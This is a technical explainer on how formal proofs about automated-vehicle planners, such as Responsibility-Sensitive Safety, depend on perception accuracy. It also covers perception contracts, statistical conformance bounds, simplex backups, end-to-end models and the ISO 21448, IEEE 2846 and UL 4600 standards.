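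## What does a proof about the planner establish when perception can be wrong?

A proof about the planner establishes that the vehicle does not cause a collision if the object list is accurate enough and other road users stay within stated limits on how they move. The proof covers every situation that meets these conditions, including those that no test car has encountered, but it does not show how often the conditions hold.

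The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five everyday driving rules mathematically: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

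### The rule for following another car

Suppose an automated car follows another car in a single lane. The first RSS rule gives the smallest gap *d* at which the automated car can still stop in time if the front car brakes hard:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

If the result is negative, *d* is zero. The symbols have these meanings, with example values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
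|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the automated car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *t* | Response time before the automated car brakes | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Its strongest acceleration during that time | 3 m/s² |
| *b* | Its weakest braking afterwards | 5 m/s² |
| *B* | Strongest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the automated car speeds up to 21.5 m/s and covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake. It needs another 46.2 metres to stop, which makes 56.6 metres in total. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the safe distance is the difference, 31.6 metres.

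Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below *d*, and the automated car must make a "proper response". After the response time, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

### Why the rule prevents a collision

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the proof step by step, considering only the worst case, in which the front car brakes at *B* while the automated car first accelerates at *a* and then brakes at *b*. Because *B* is larger than *b*, once the automated car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the automated car stops, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments.

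Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole drive by induction. The automated car sets off only when the gap is safe. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. With several cars nearby, the planner calculates a limit on its acceleration for each of them and applies the strictest.

The condition that *B* is larger than *b* is easy to overlook, but Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail without it, when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² and follows a lorry that can manage only 5 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the automated car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the automated car responds late and closes in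 by 3.7 metres before its better brakes take effect, so starting any closer than that, it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

### The same rule with a wrong object list

Now suppose the front car is still travelling at 20 m/s but perception estimates its speed as 22 m/s. The planner calculates that the front car needs 30.25 metres to stop instead of 25, and the rule returns a safe distance of 26.4 metres. The automated car follows about 5 metres too close while complying with the proved rule. If the worst case occurs, it hits the front car at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). The theorem is still true, but its condition that the perceived speed is correct did not hold.

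The wrong reading does not always lead to a crash. If the automated car holds its speed during the response time, it stops within 50 metres and needs a gap of only 25 metres. The formula allows for acceleration during that time, and the unused allowance covers the perception error. Engineers can't count on this, because the rule permits the planner to accelerate by the full amount.

Only errors in one direction are dangerous here. If perception reads the speed as 18 m/s or underestimates the gap, the automated car just keeps a longer gap than it needs.

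If perception misses the front car altogether, the rule imposes no limit for that car, because the planner checks the gap only to cars on the object list. The automated car could accelerate into the missed car without breaking the rule.

If the object is a ghost, the rule instead makes the automated car brake for nothing. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, calls this uncomfortable but says it will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Under RSS, a driver who runs into the back of the braking car is responsible for the collision. But ISO 21448's example for emergency braking counts injuries from false braking against the braking function. A planner could therefore satisfy its proof while the vehicle misses its acceptance criterion.

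### How much risk remains

The theorem also gives a limit on risk. Suppose all the other assumptions hold, including those about other drivers and about the automated car's own brakes. If the car nevertheless causes a collision, the perception assumption must have failed. Over any period of driving, therefore:

*P*(self-caused collision) ≤ *P*(perception assumption fails)

If the perception assumption fails in at most one of every million hours, the car causes a collision in at most one of every million hours. If the other assumptions can fail too, engineers have to add the probability that they fail to this bound.

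The limit is useful only if perception can usually meet the assumption. The car-following rule as written takes exact values, which no sensor provides. An assumption that the speed is exactly right would always fail, and the limit would be 100%. Engineers therefore have to build a tolerance into the rule. For example, if the planner subtracts 2 m/s from every measured speed, a reading of 20 m/s leads to a gap of 36.4 metres. The proof then holds as long as perception never overestimates the speed by more than 2 m/s. A wider tolerance makes failures rarer but requires longer gaps.

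The limit can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose perception error exceeds the tolerance once in 1,000 hours, and the front car brakes hard in one of every 10,000 such episodes. The actual collision rate is then about one in 10 million hours, but the proof alone supports only a limit of one in 1,000 hours. To claim the lower rate, engineers need data on how often perception errors and hard braking coincide, because a condition such as low sun might cause both.

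Hoss and colleagues describe an extension of RSS that applies similar reasoning to individual decisions. The perception system outputs a range of possible surroundings and a confidence level that the true surroundings are within it. The planner chooses only actions that are safe for the whole range, so the confidence level becomes a lower bound on the probability that the chosen action is safe. The bound is wrong wherever the detector is overconfident, as it might be about wheelchair users.

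### What the proof changes about the evidence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that without a proof, a team may have to repeat its road tests after changing one line of the planner's code. A team that has a proof can recheck it instead and concentrate its statistical testing on perception, doing much of that testing on recorded data.

The proof also makes the question about perception more precise. For the car-following rule, the team has to find out how often perception misses a car ahead, or overestimates the gap or the car's speed by more than the tolerance. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* similarly divides the safety argument into guaranteed performance of perception and guaranteed performance of planning and control. One sample requirement is to detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position error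 of at most 0.5 metres and a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁹.

A precise requirement can still be very hard to meet. By the zero-failure bound, showing this miss probability directly with 95% confidence would require testing perception on three billion pedestrians without a miss.

### How RSS itself treats sensing errors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues design the planner assuming a "utopic" description of the world, free of sensing errors. Later in the paper, they list four kinds of error: a missed object, a ghost (a detected object that does not exist), a wrong position or speed, and a wrong meaning, such as the wrong colour for a traffic light. They treat an error as relevant to safety only if it makes a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

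This approach excludes many errors, such as Weast's example of an unnoticed object 50 metres off the side of the road, which would not have changed what the car did. But some errors that look small do count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. A position error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, can place the vehicle beside the road instead of in the car's lane. If the vehicle is in the lane, the car has to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. The researchers therefore propose measuring sideways position relative to the lanes.

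They expect ordinary measurement errors to do little harm because a planner designed for comfort keeps the car well away from the safe-distance limit. This is plausible on an open road, but the theorem does not require comfortable driving, and a car in dense traffic may drive much closer to the limit.

Their target for misses and ghosts is one safety-critical error in a billion hours. They propose to reach it by taking a majority vote among three separately developed sensing subsystems. If each subsystem's probability of making either type of error is at most *p*, the combined system's is at most 6*cp*². The factor *c* limits how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. If *p* is 10⁻⁵, meeting the target requires a *c* of at most about 1.7, but a correlation of just 0.01 between the subsystems' errors would raise *c* to about 1,000.

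Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that *c* stays low because bad weather makes a camera miss objects but a lidar detect objects that are not there. Their argument is reasonable, but it concerns the physics of sensors. It needs measurements to support it, and the proof about the planner does not help.

Weast also relies on redundancy, partly on the grounds that testing a single sensing system for 10 million hours at 30 mph would take 30 billion miles, though the correct figure is 300 million.

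### Where SOTIF leaves room for a planner proof

The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 defines a driving policy as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable control actions at vehicle level", a definition that fits RSS well. The draft also gives failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front as an example of what an insufficiency of specification can cause. A developer could fill that gap in the specification with the RSS formula.

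Two parts of the standard are directly relevant to a planner proof. Annex D.1 of the draft is titled "Guidance for driving policy specification", and Clause 10.4 covers "Planning algorithm verification". Only these titles are public, so it is unclear whether either part mentions formal proofs. The contents list of the published edition, ISO (2022), marks Annex D as informative, so developers do not have to follow it.

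ISO 21448 introduces a "vehicle-level SOTIF strategy", a set of requirements that can include how the vehicle should behave. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) objects that the standard gives no guidance on how to specify that behaviour. The title of Annex D.1 suggests that the standard does give some guidance on driving policy, though perhaps not the formalised process the paper calls for.

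A proof would fit most naturally under Clause 10.4 of ISO 21448. Engineers would then need evidence from sensing verification, under Clause 10.3, that perception meets the proof's assumption. Clause 4.4.3 also lets a supplier develop a part as an "element out of context", before anyone knows which vehicle will use it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies this to a trajectory planner intended for several driving functions. The supplier states its assumptions about the rest of the vehicle, and the car maker checks them when it integrates the planner. If the supplier's proof tolerates speed errors up to 2 m/s, the car maker has to show that its perception keeps speed errors within that limit.

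UL 4600 lets developers choose their evidence, provided the argument is sound. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns the overarching safety case to UL 4600 and the formalising of assumptions to another standard, IEEE 2846. In a safety case, a planner proof would support one claim, and the perception assumption would be a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

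### IEEE 2846 and the behaviour of others

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, covers the proof's assumptions about other road users. According to IEEE's overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022), developers must consider a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For example, when a car follows another road user, the assumption is that the road user ahead never brakes harder than a set maximum, which the overview gives as a symbol without a number.

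The standard's initial scenarios include driving between two other vehicles, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing a junction with a blocked view. According to IEEE, a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user, and a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose the values. The overview lists formal methods among seven ways to verify that a safety model uses the assumptions, but sets no pass/fail criteria for a scenario.

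*WG*, the IEEE 2846 working group's page, places perception errors outside the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the overall system's safety. A developer who follows IEEE 2846 therefore has a sound basis for only part of the proof's conditions. The overview's claim that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk is too broad because the framework leaves out the risk from missed pedestrians.

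### Choosing the limits

The proof's practical value depends on the limits that people choose. Changing one value at a time in the following example has these effects:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 36.6 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 49.4 m |
| Planner treats the front car as stationary | 56.6 m |
| Automated car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62.4 m |

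IEEE's overview cites a German regulation that lets automated vehicles assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². If a planner assumes 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 metres too short. The gap is short by almost the same amount if perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit on the front car's braking makes the assumption more likely to hold but also makes the automated car more defensive. They want regulators to set the values. Choosing a maximum speed for pedestrians is just as difficult. The studies in IEEE's overview report maximum speeds from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. A car that planned for 12.4 m/s would have to slow down for almost anyone on the pavement.

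Koopman and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit is a true worst case. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but owners can fit better brakes or tyres. The automated car's own braking can also be weaker than expected if its brakes overheat or the road is icy, steep or curved. If engineers assumed an icy hill everywhere, few people would want to use the car. But Koopman and colleagues write that calling a limit "worst case" when it is only usually true "simply buries the problem".

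One response is to derive the limits from data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does this for four scenarios, using recorded traffic and a measurable rate of occurrence. The limits are then not based on judgement alone, but some drivers will still exceed them, and engineers have to include the probability of this in the remaining risk.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. An icy hill and a dry, level road would be separate regions. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region, which requires it to recognise ice. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) similarly uses an estimate of road friction, made while driving, to calculate how hard the front car can brake. If the software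 estimates a friction coefficient of 0.6 when the true value is 0.8, the gap in the example will be about 8.5 metres too short. Both methods give more realistic limits, but they also depend on perception being right about more things.

### When other drivers break the assumptions

Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because other drivers may not follow the rules. The fifth RSS rule still requires the automated car to avoid a crash if it can, but no theorem guarantees that it can. If the car can't avoid the crash, RSS can help decide who was responsible.

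Sometimes no one involved in a collision is clearly responsible. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, an automated car follows another car at a safe distance. The front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped vehicle, which the automated car can't avoid. Under RSS, the automated car may assume that the front car will keep a safe distance from anything ahead of it. The front car fails to do so, but it isn't part of the collision. At 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², the automated car would need a gap of at least 45 metres to protect against such cases, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider too long for normal motorway driving.

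Crashes caused by other road users can still injure the people in the automated car. If an acceptance criterion counts all injuries, the safety case has to include these crashes even though the proof does not cover them. BMW's criterion for its level 3 system matches the proof more closely because it leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. The proof is useful under either criterion because it makes clear which behaviour it excludes, so engineers can estimate how often that behaviour occurs.

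### If perception causes most of the risk

Proving the planner correct removes little risk if planner errors cause few collisions. If, for example, perception errors cause nine of every ten collisions for which the automated car is responsible, even a perfect planner could prevent at most one in ten.

The "simplex architecture", the usual way of adding RSS to a complex planner, does not solve this. Hasuo explains that real planners are hard to verify because they combine numerical optimisation with machine learning, and that engineers would need a proved rule for every driving scenario. The simplex architecture avoids part of that problem. A complex controller normally drives the car while a decision module monitors the RSS conditions. When a condition is about to fail, the module switches control to a simpler controller that carries out the proper response. The proof has to cover only the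 decision module and the simpler controller, and only in the scenarios that have a rule.

This protects against bad decisions by the complex controller. But if the decision module receives the same object list, a pedestrian missing from that list is missing for both controllers and won't trigger the module to intervene.

However, the Tempe crash shows that rules written by engineers can be at fault too. Anyone trying to prove that the car would stop for the woman would have had to state how the software predicted her path. This might have exposed the rule that discarded her tracking history.

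Weast adds that RSS can assume an object will behave in the worst reasonable way, whatever class the software assigns to it. The proof would then require perception only to report an object in roughly the right place, which is easier than giving it a correct and stable label. However, the car would have to slow down for harmless objects as if they might move into its path.

### Recent work on verified planners

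When Hasuo wrote in 2022, the proofs for RSS rules had been done only by hand, which leaves room for mistakes. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models an RSS safety architecture in Event-B, a method in which engineers add detail in steps and prove that each step preserves the properties already established. The case studies, in which a car has to reach a target location among other vehicles, leave out perception errors. To account for them, the paper suggests assuming a limit on the difference between the perceived and the true location and calculating a safety margin from that limit.

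Other researchers verify planners that are neural networks. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons, while these planners often have millions. They sample paths from the large planner and train a small network to follow them. They then verify the small network together with the robot's motion to find a region the robot is guaranteed to stay in. The robot uses verified paths from a library wherever it safely can. The method improved safety in simulations of ground robots and quadcopters and on one real wheeled robot, but it has yet to be shown on a car in traffic. The robot also needs to know where the obstacles are to conclude that a region is free of collisions.

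*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) allows for uncertainty about the robot's own position. For each point on a planned path, its algorithm quickly calculates an upper bound on the worst-case probability of a collision, and if that bound is too high, it runs a slower, exact calculation. Both steps take the set of obstacles as given, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the algorithm can approve a path through where the pedestrian is standing.

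## Can the planner's assumptions about perception be written down and checked?

Engineers can write down the planner's assumptions as limits on perception errors and prove that the vehicle stays safe within those limits. They still have to measure whether perception errors stay within the limits, by comparing perception's output with labels or with a better sensor. This approach is harder to apply to driving models trained end to end, because they turn sensor data directly into a path and may have no object list to set limits on.

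### Perception contracts

A fixed tolerance, such as 2 m/s on the front car's speed, is simple but stricter than some situations require. A car in the middle of its lane can safely misjudge its position by more than a car at the edge can. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) work out the tolerance for each situation and call the result a perception contract.

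A perception contract starts with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect. The proof of safety uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every control step. Let *x* be the true state of the car, *g* the controller and *f* the equations of motion. For each *x*, the contract gives a set *M*(*x*) of tolerable perceived values. The contract has to be correct, meaning that if the controller acts on any value *y* in *M*(*x*), the next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) still satisfies the invariant. Perception also has to conform to the contract, meaning that its output in state *x* lies in *M*(*x*) whatever the light or weather.

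Engineers can prove correctness because they have equations for *f* and *g*. Proving conformance would require a formal description of which images belong to which true state, and nobody has one.

A learning program proposes a contract that covers the harmless errors in the data. An optimiser then searches for an error that the contract allows but that breaks the invariant, and the program revises the contract. Astorga and colleagues tried this on a simulated electric vehicle that follows its lane at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) using the LaneNet network. They generated 24,144 images with known positions and divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions.

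Their first invariant required the vehicle to get closer to the centre of the lane at every step. A tiny error makes that impossible for a vehicle already at the centre, and LaneNet's errors broke the invariant in 18 regions. After the researchers relaxed it near the centre, errors still broke it in 10 regions. In one set-up, the program found contracts for 38 of the 40 regions. On 800 new simulated drives, such contracts correctly classified 99.9% of readings as harmless or harmful in regions where LaneNet had been reliable, but only 80% in regions where it had not.

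A contract is a stricter test than watching the vehicle drive. On one three-lane road, LaneNet detected only two lanes. The vehicle still satisfied the invariant at low speed, so a test drive at that speed would have passed. The same error would have violated the invariant at higher speed, and it violates the contract at any speed.

In a project under ISO/PAS 8800, the contract could serve as a requirement on the AI system, and each labelled image would be a test case with a clear pass/fail criterion. A UL 4600 safety case could present correctness as a proved claim and conformance as a separate claim supported by tests. A simulator supplies the true state exactly, but on the road the true state comes from a reference sensor or human labels, so any gap in the labelling rules affects the measured conformance.

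### How many samples conformance needs

Wider tolerances are easier for perception to meet, but they make it harder to prove that the whole system is safe. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) look for a balance in a system that lands an aircraft by camera. Their program fits the tolerances to a sample of perception's errors and checks whether the landing is still safe. If it isn't, the program narrows the range of conditions and tries again, until it finds either a contract under which the landing is provably safe or a counterexample. The program found that low sun, among other conditions, could endanger the landing. For a team using ISO 21448, low sun is then a triggering condition already linked to its effect on the vehicle, and a candidate for exclusion from the ODD.

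In a successor paper, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) address the ODD directly. They use a function whose value must keep falling as the aircraft settles on its course, and look for the range of conditions in which it keeps falling despite perception errors.

The 2023 paper also bounds conformance statistically. If a share *p̂* of *n* samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least:

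*p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

At 95% confidence, about 15,000 samples reduce the gap between the measured and the true share to one percentage point. Reducing it to one in a million would take 1.5 trillion. If no sample violates the contract, the zero-failure bound requires only three million samples for one in a million. Both formulas assume that engineers fixed the contract before drawing the samples, but the program fits the contract to the same samples, so a safety case would need fresh ones.

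### Using a contract while driving

A car on the road has no access to its true state, so it can't check whether its perception conforms to the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse, with a second network that estimates which true states could have produced the current reading. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. For example, if the camera places the car ahead at 30 metres but fog has caused errors of up to 8 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 metres.

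They tested this in 54 simulated drives behind another car, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, every drive was safe. With learned perception, the car left its lane or hit the other car in all 45 drives in fog or rain, and in none of the others. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%.

The method guarantees safety only if the estimated states always include the true one. On new data they included it 91.2% of the time, and the researchers traced the 12 remaining failures to violations of this condition. The results also depended on the controller: with the same perception and the same second network, the correction rescued 6 of 15 drives with one steering method, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. A team that changes its controller would therefore have to test the correction again.

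Such a correction could count as a runtime measure under ISO/PAS 8800. But the second network is also learned, so its reliability needs separate evidence, especially for weather missing from its training data.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues note that nobody had studied what contracts guarantee when conditions change. They give each perception error a range of probabilities and calculate the lowest chance of success within those ranges. They then use data from a new environment to estimate how likely the ranges are to still apply.

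In a simulated task of reaching a target, the guaranteed success rate was at least 58%, and the confidence that this guarantee still applied under unchanged conditions was between 65% and 78%. The simulated agent succeeded every time, so the guarantee was very cautious. When the researchers shifted the sensor errors strongly, success fell to about half or less, and confidence fell to zero. They left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether the guarantee should still apply to them, though a car fleet would usually face gradual change. The confidence figures are also medians over all states, so confidence could be lower in up to half of the states.

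Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, apply the same kind of model to automatic braking with a current object detector, YOLO11, in a driving simulator. They prove that their model is conservative enough "with high probability", so this guarantee is also statistical.

### Generating the weakest sufficient assumption

Fitting a contract requires data from a particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that instead uses only a model of the controller and the vehicle. The program computes every sequence of perception outputs that keeps the vehicle safe. This set is the weakest sufficient assumption, because it excludes only sequences that could lead to an unsafe state.

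Their case is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. It must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The simplest model divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine combinations. Suppose the aircraft is on the right and heading further right. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine possible perception outputs make the controller turn left:

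| Perceived position | Perceived heading | Is the output true? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes |
| Centre | Right | No |
| Right | Straight | No |

The network can therefore safely confuse these three combinations, but any of the other six outputs is dangerous. Testers can apply this rule to a single labelled image, and the researchers' industrial partner uses such rules to help define requirements for the network. The assumptions also stay small. A model with 92,709 states produced an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

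The program can also generate an assumption that refers only to perception's outputs, so a monitor can check it during operation without knowing the aircraft's true position. The monitor can infer the position from the controller's commands because the modelled aircraft starts at a known point and moves exactly as commanded. A skid or a gust of wind would make the inference wrong. This is harder on a road because a pedestrian's movements can't be inferred from the car's commands. If no sequence of outputs can guarantee safety, none satisfies the assumption, and the monitor would never let the vehicle move.

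The monitor's conditions are hard to meet even on the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues used results from 11,108 images to estimate how often it would stop the aircraft. For both networks they tried, the probability of a stop approached 1 as the journey grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

Three of the four researchers continued this work with Watson and Alur in *Scenario-based compositional verification of autonomous systems with neural perception* (2025), which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) cites. As its title indicates, their paper splits the verification by scenario. A SOTIF team already organises its tests by scenario, so it could set a separate perception requirement for each one.

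### Passing uncertainty to the planner

Perception can also report its uncertainty at each moment so that the planner can adjust its margins. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) represents this uncertainty as a probability for each possible state of the world. *PURSS* (2020) builds on the same idea; it is the extension of RSS in which the planner takes only actions that are safe for the whole reported range.

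PURSS also provides a test for perception. As Hoss and colleagues explain, RSS assigns a set of safe actions to any description of the surroundings. Testers calculate this set twice, once from perception's output and once from a reference system's. If perception's set includes an action missing from the reference set, the perception error is a potential safety risk.

In the car-following example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the safe distance is 31.6 metres. If the real gap is 29 metres and perception reads the front car's speed as 22 m/s, the planner requires only 26.4 metres and may accelerate when it should brake, so the reading fails the test. If the gap is 33 metres and perception reads 18 m/s, the planner brakes needlessly, but the reading passes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly uses the RSS distance to decide which missed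 objects are critical.

Other planners account for the uncertainty by leaving extra space. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, limit the probability that the car needs more space than it keeps. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) enlarges the outline of each obstacle to cover position errors up to a chosen confidence level. If errors in the two horizontal directions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the outline must extend 0.9 metres further for 99% confidence and 1.6 metres further for 99.9999%.

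Enlarging the outline by the last 0.7 metres seems to make the planner 10,000 times safer, but that holds only if the error model is accurate for extreme errors. If perception mixes up two objects once in 1,000 readings and is wrong by several metres, the larger outline still fails about that often. Enlarging outlines also doesn't help with objects that perception misses. Koopman and colleagues chose not to feed statistical distributions through the RSS equations.

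Under the standards, this approach is a design measure and an assumption in the safety case that the reported uncertainty is accurate. A monitor can check for situations in which that uncertainty is probably inaccurate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a learned monitor of this kind and uses it in a safety case for approaching a stopped car. The case assumes that another monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD. Every false alarm makes working perception unavailable.

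### A simpler detector beside the learned one

Engineers can analyse some older detection algorithms completely. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for an algorithm that groups neighbouring lidar points into objects by geometry, without a neural network. The algorithm can't tell a pedestrian from a post, but it will always detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

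This rule gives a safe speed. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The algorithm then detects anything 1 metre tall from 80 metres away, and a car travelling at 108 km/h can stop in that distance if it brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second. The algorithm is certain to detect a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres, which limits the safe speed to about 32 km/h.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) adds this detector as a backup that stops the car when the learned system misses an obstacle. Stopping for everything nearby makes the car hard to use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) therefore let the backup use one output of the learned system, the lane boundaries. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car only releases the accelerator. They simulated missed obstacles by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, with 10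 runs for each case.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the lidar backup | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the backup and learned lane boundaries | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Under ISO 21448, the backup would be a modification that reduces a known risk. A proof about its detection rule could support a claim in the safety case, whereas a learned detector has only test results. The proof covers only cases where the sensors work and the obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car. It would not have covered the woman in the Tempe crash, who was walking across the car's path.

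Using the learned lane boundaries adds a further risk because it changes how the car behaves when they are wrong. If the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the older design would still brake, but the new one might only release the accelerator. Something like glare could cause both errors at once, because both outputs come from the same sensor data. The guarantee itself is unchanged, as Bansal and colleagues argue, because the older design never covered lane errors either.

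### Driving models without an object list

An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Information about a pedestrian may be spread over thousands of internal numbers, with no single item representing the pedestrian. Engineers then have no perceived value to compare with the true one, as a perception contract requires, and they can't prove anything about the planner separately.

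They can still specify what the vehicle must do. "Do not hit a pedestrian" and "keep the RSS distance" are rules about behaviour, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to apply however a developer implements the driving. But checking such a rule requires knowing where the other road users are, which labels or a simulator can provide in testing but which has to come from another perception system on the road.

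*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to monitor a system without an object list. It states rules over time, such as that a robot must not drop an object before reaching the box, and defines their conditions using the network's internal numbers. Someone still has to show that a pattern of numbers reliably means "holding an object". For a car, they would have to show which patterns mean "pedestrian ahead", which again depends on labelled examples.

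### How the standards apply to a single network

Much of ISO 21448 still applies when one network does both sensing and planning. Developers can identify hazards, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, without knowing what is inside the vehicle. They can set the same acceptance criteria, look for triggering conditions such as low sun, and test the whole car. The standard's sense-plan-act model and its separate headings for verifying sensing and planning are harder to apply. The public headings don't show what ISO expects for a combined network. A team could treat the network as a single element whose output insufficiency is a bad path, but the team would then lose the step of checking sensing alone.

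ISO/PAS 8800 also applies, because it covers any system that contains an AI model, but the content of its duties changes. For example, a requirement to detect wheelchair users at a stated distance becomes a requirement to slow down for them in time. If the network learns by imitating human drivers, the "label" is what a driver did, and a driver may have slowed for a red light just as a wheelchair user came into view. When analysing the dataset, developers must then check whether the recordings contain enough cases in which the wheelchair user was the only reason to slow down.

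The Warwick and Wayve paper *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* concludes in a case study on end-to-end driving that developers can't rely on standards alone, because validated standards and guidance for this technology are lacking.

### Three substitutes for the missing interface

Some end-to-end models produce auxiliary outputs, such as lane boundaries or detected objects, alongside the path. TransFuser++, the learned model in Bansal and colleagues' main experiment, does this for lanes. Engineers can test these outputs as they would any detector's, but a correct output doesn't show that the network used it to choose the path. A model could report a pedestrian and still choose a path that hits them. Software can catch this by comparing the path with the reported objects, but it can't catch a pedestrian who is neither reported nor avoided.

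A separate rule-based checker doesn't rely on the network's own output. In Synergistic Simplex, a recent example, the checker could only stop the car when it found an obstacle in the lane, because the end-to-end model, TransFuser++, can't accept outside constraints. With a separate planner that did accept constraints, tested in another simulator, the checker could pass on the obstacle's position, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

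The third substitute is evidence about the whole vehicle and how its developer builds it. The Warwick and Wayve framework divides the safety case into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. Each part covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment, a scheme borrowed from factory quality control. None of this requires an object list. This evidence can show that a developer has covered each stage of the work, but evidence that the car rarely hits anyone must come from driving and simulation.

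### Does losing the interface weaken assurance?

Supporters of end-to-end models can argue that the object list is itself dangerous. In the Tempe crash, path prediction depended on a label that kept changing. A network that passes on richer information needn't force an uncertain object into one class. Supporters can add that a proof about the planner always depended on a measured claim about perception, so the final claim was statistical with or without the interface. An acceptance criterion also describes the behaviour of the whole car, which is what the public is exposed to.

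The argument for keeping the interface is that it makes evidence easier to gather and faults easier to find. As BMW's example showed, a team that can justify its assumptions about how its sensor channels fail together needs far fewer test encounters than one that tests only the whole car. It can also test a new detector by replaying recordings through it. An end-to-end model chooses the path itself, so testing it requires simulated sensor data that respond to its driving, which are hard to make realistic. Retraining the model can change perception and planning at once, so earlier proofs and tests of either part no longer apply.

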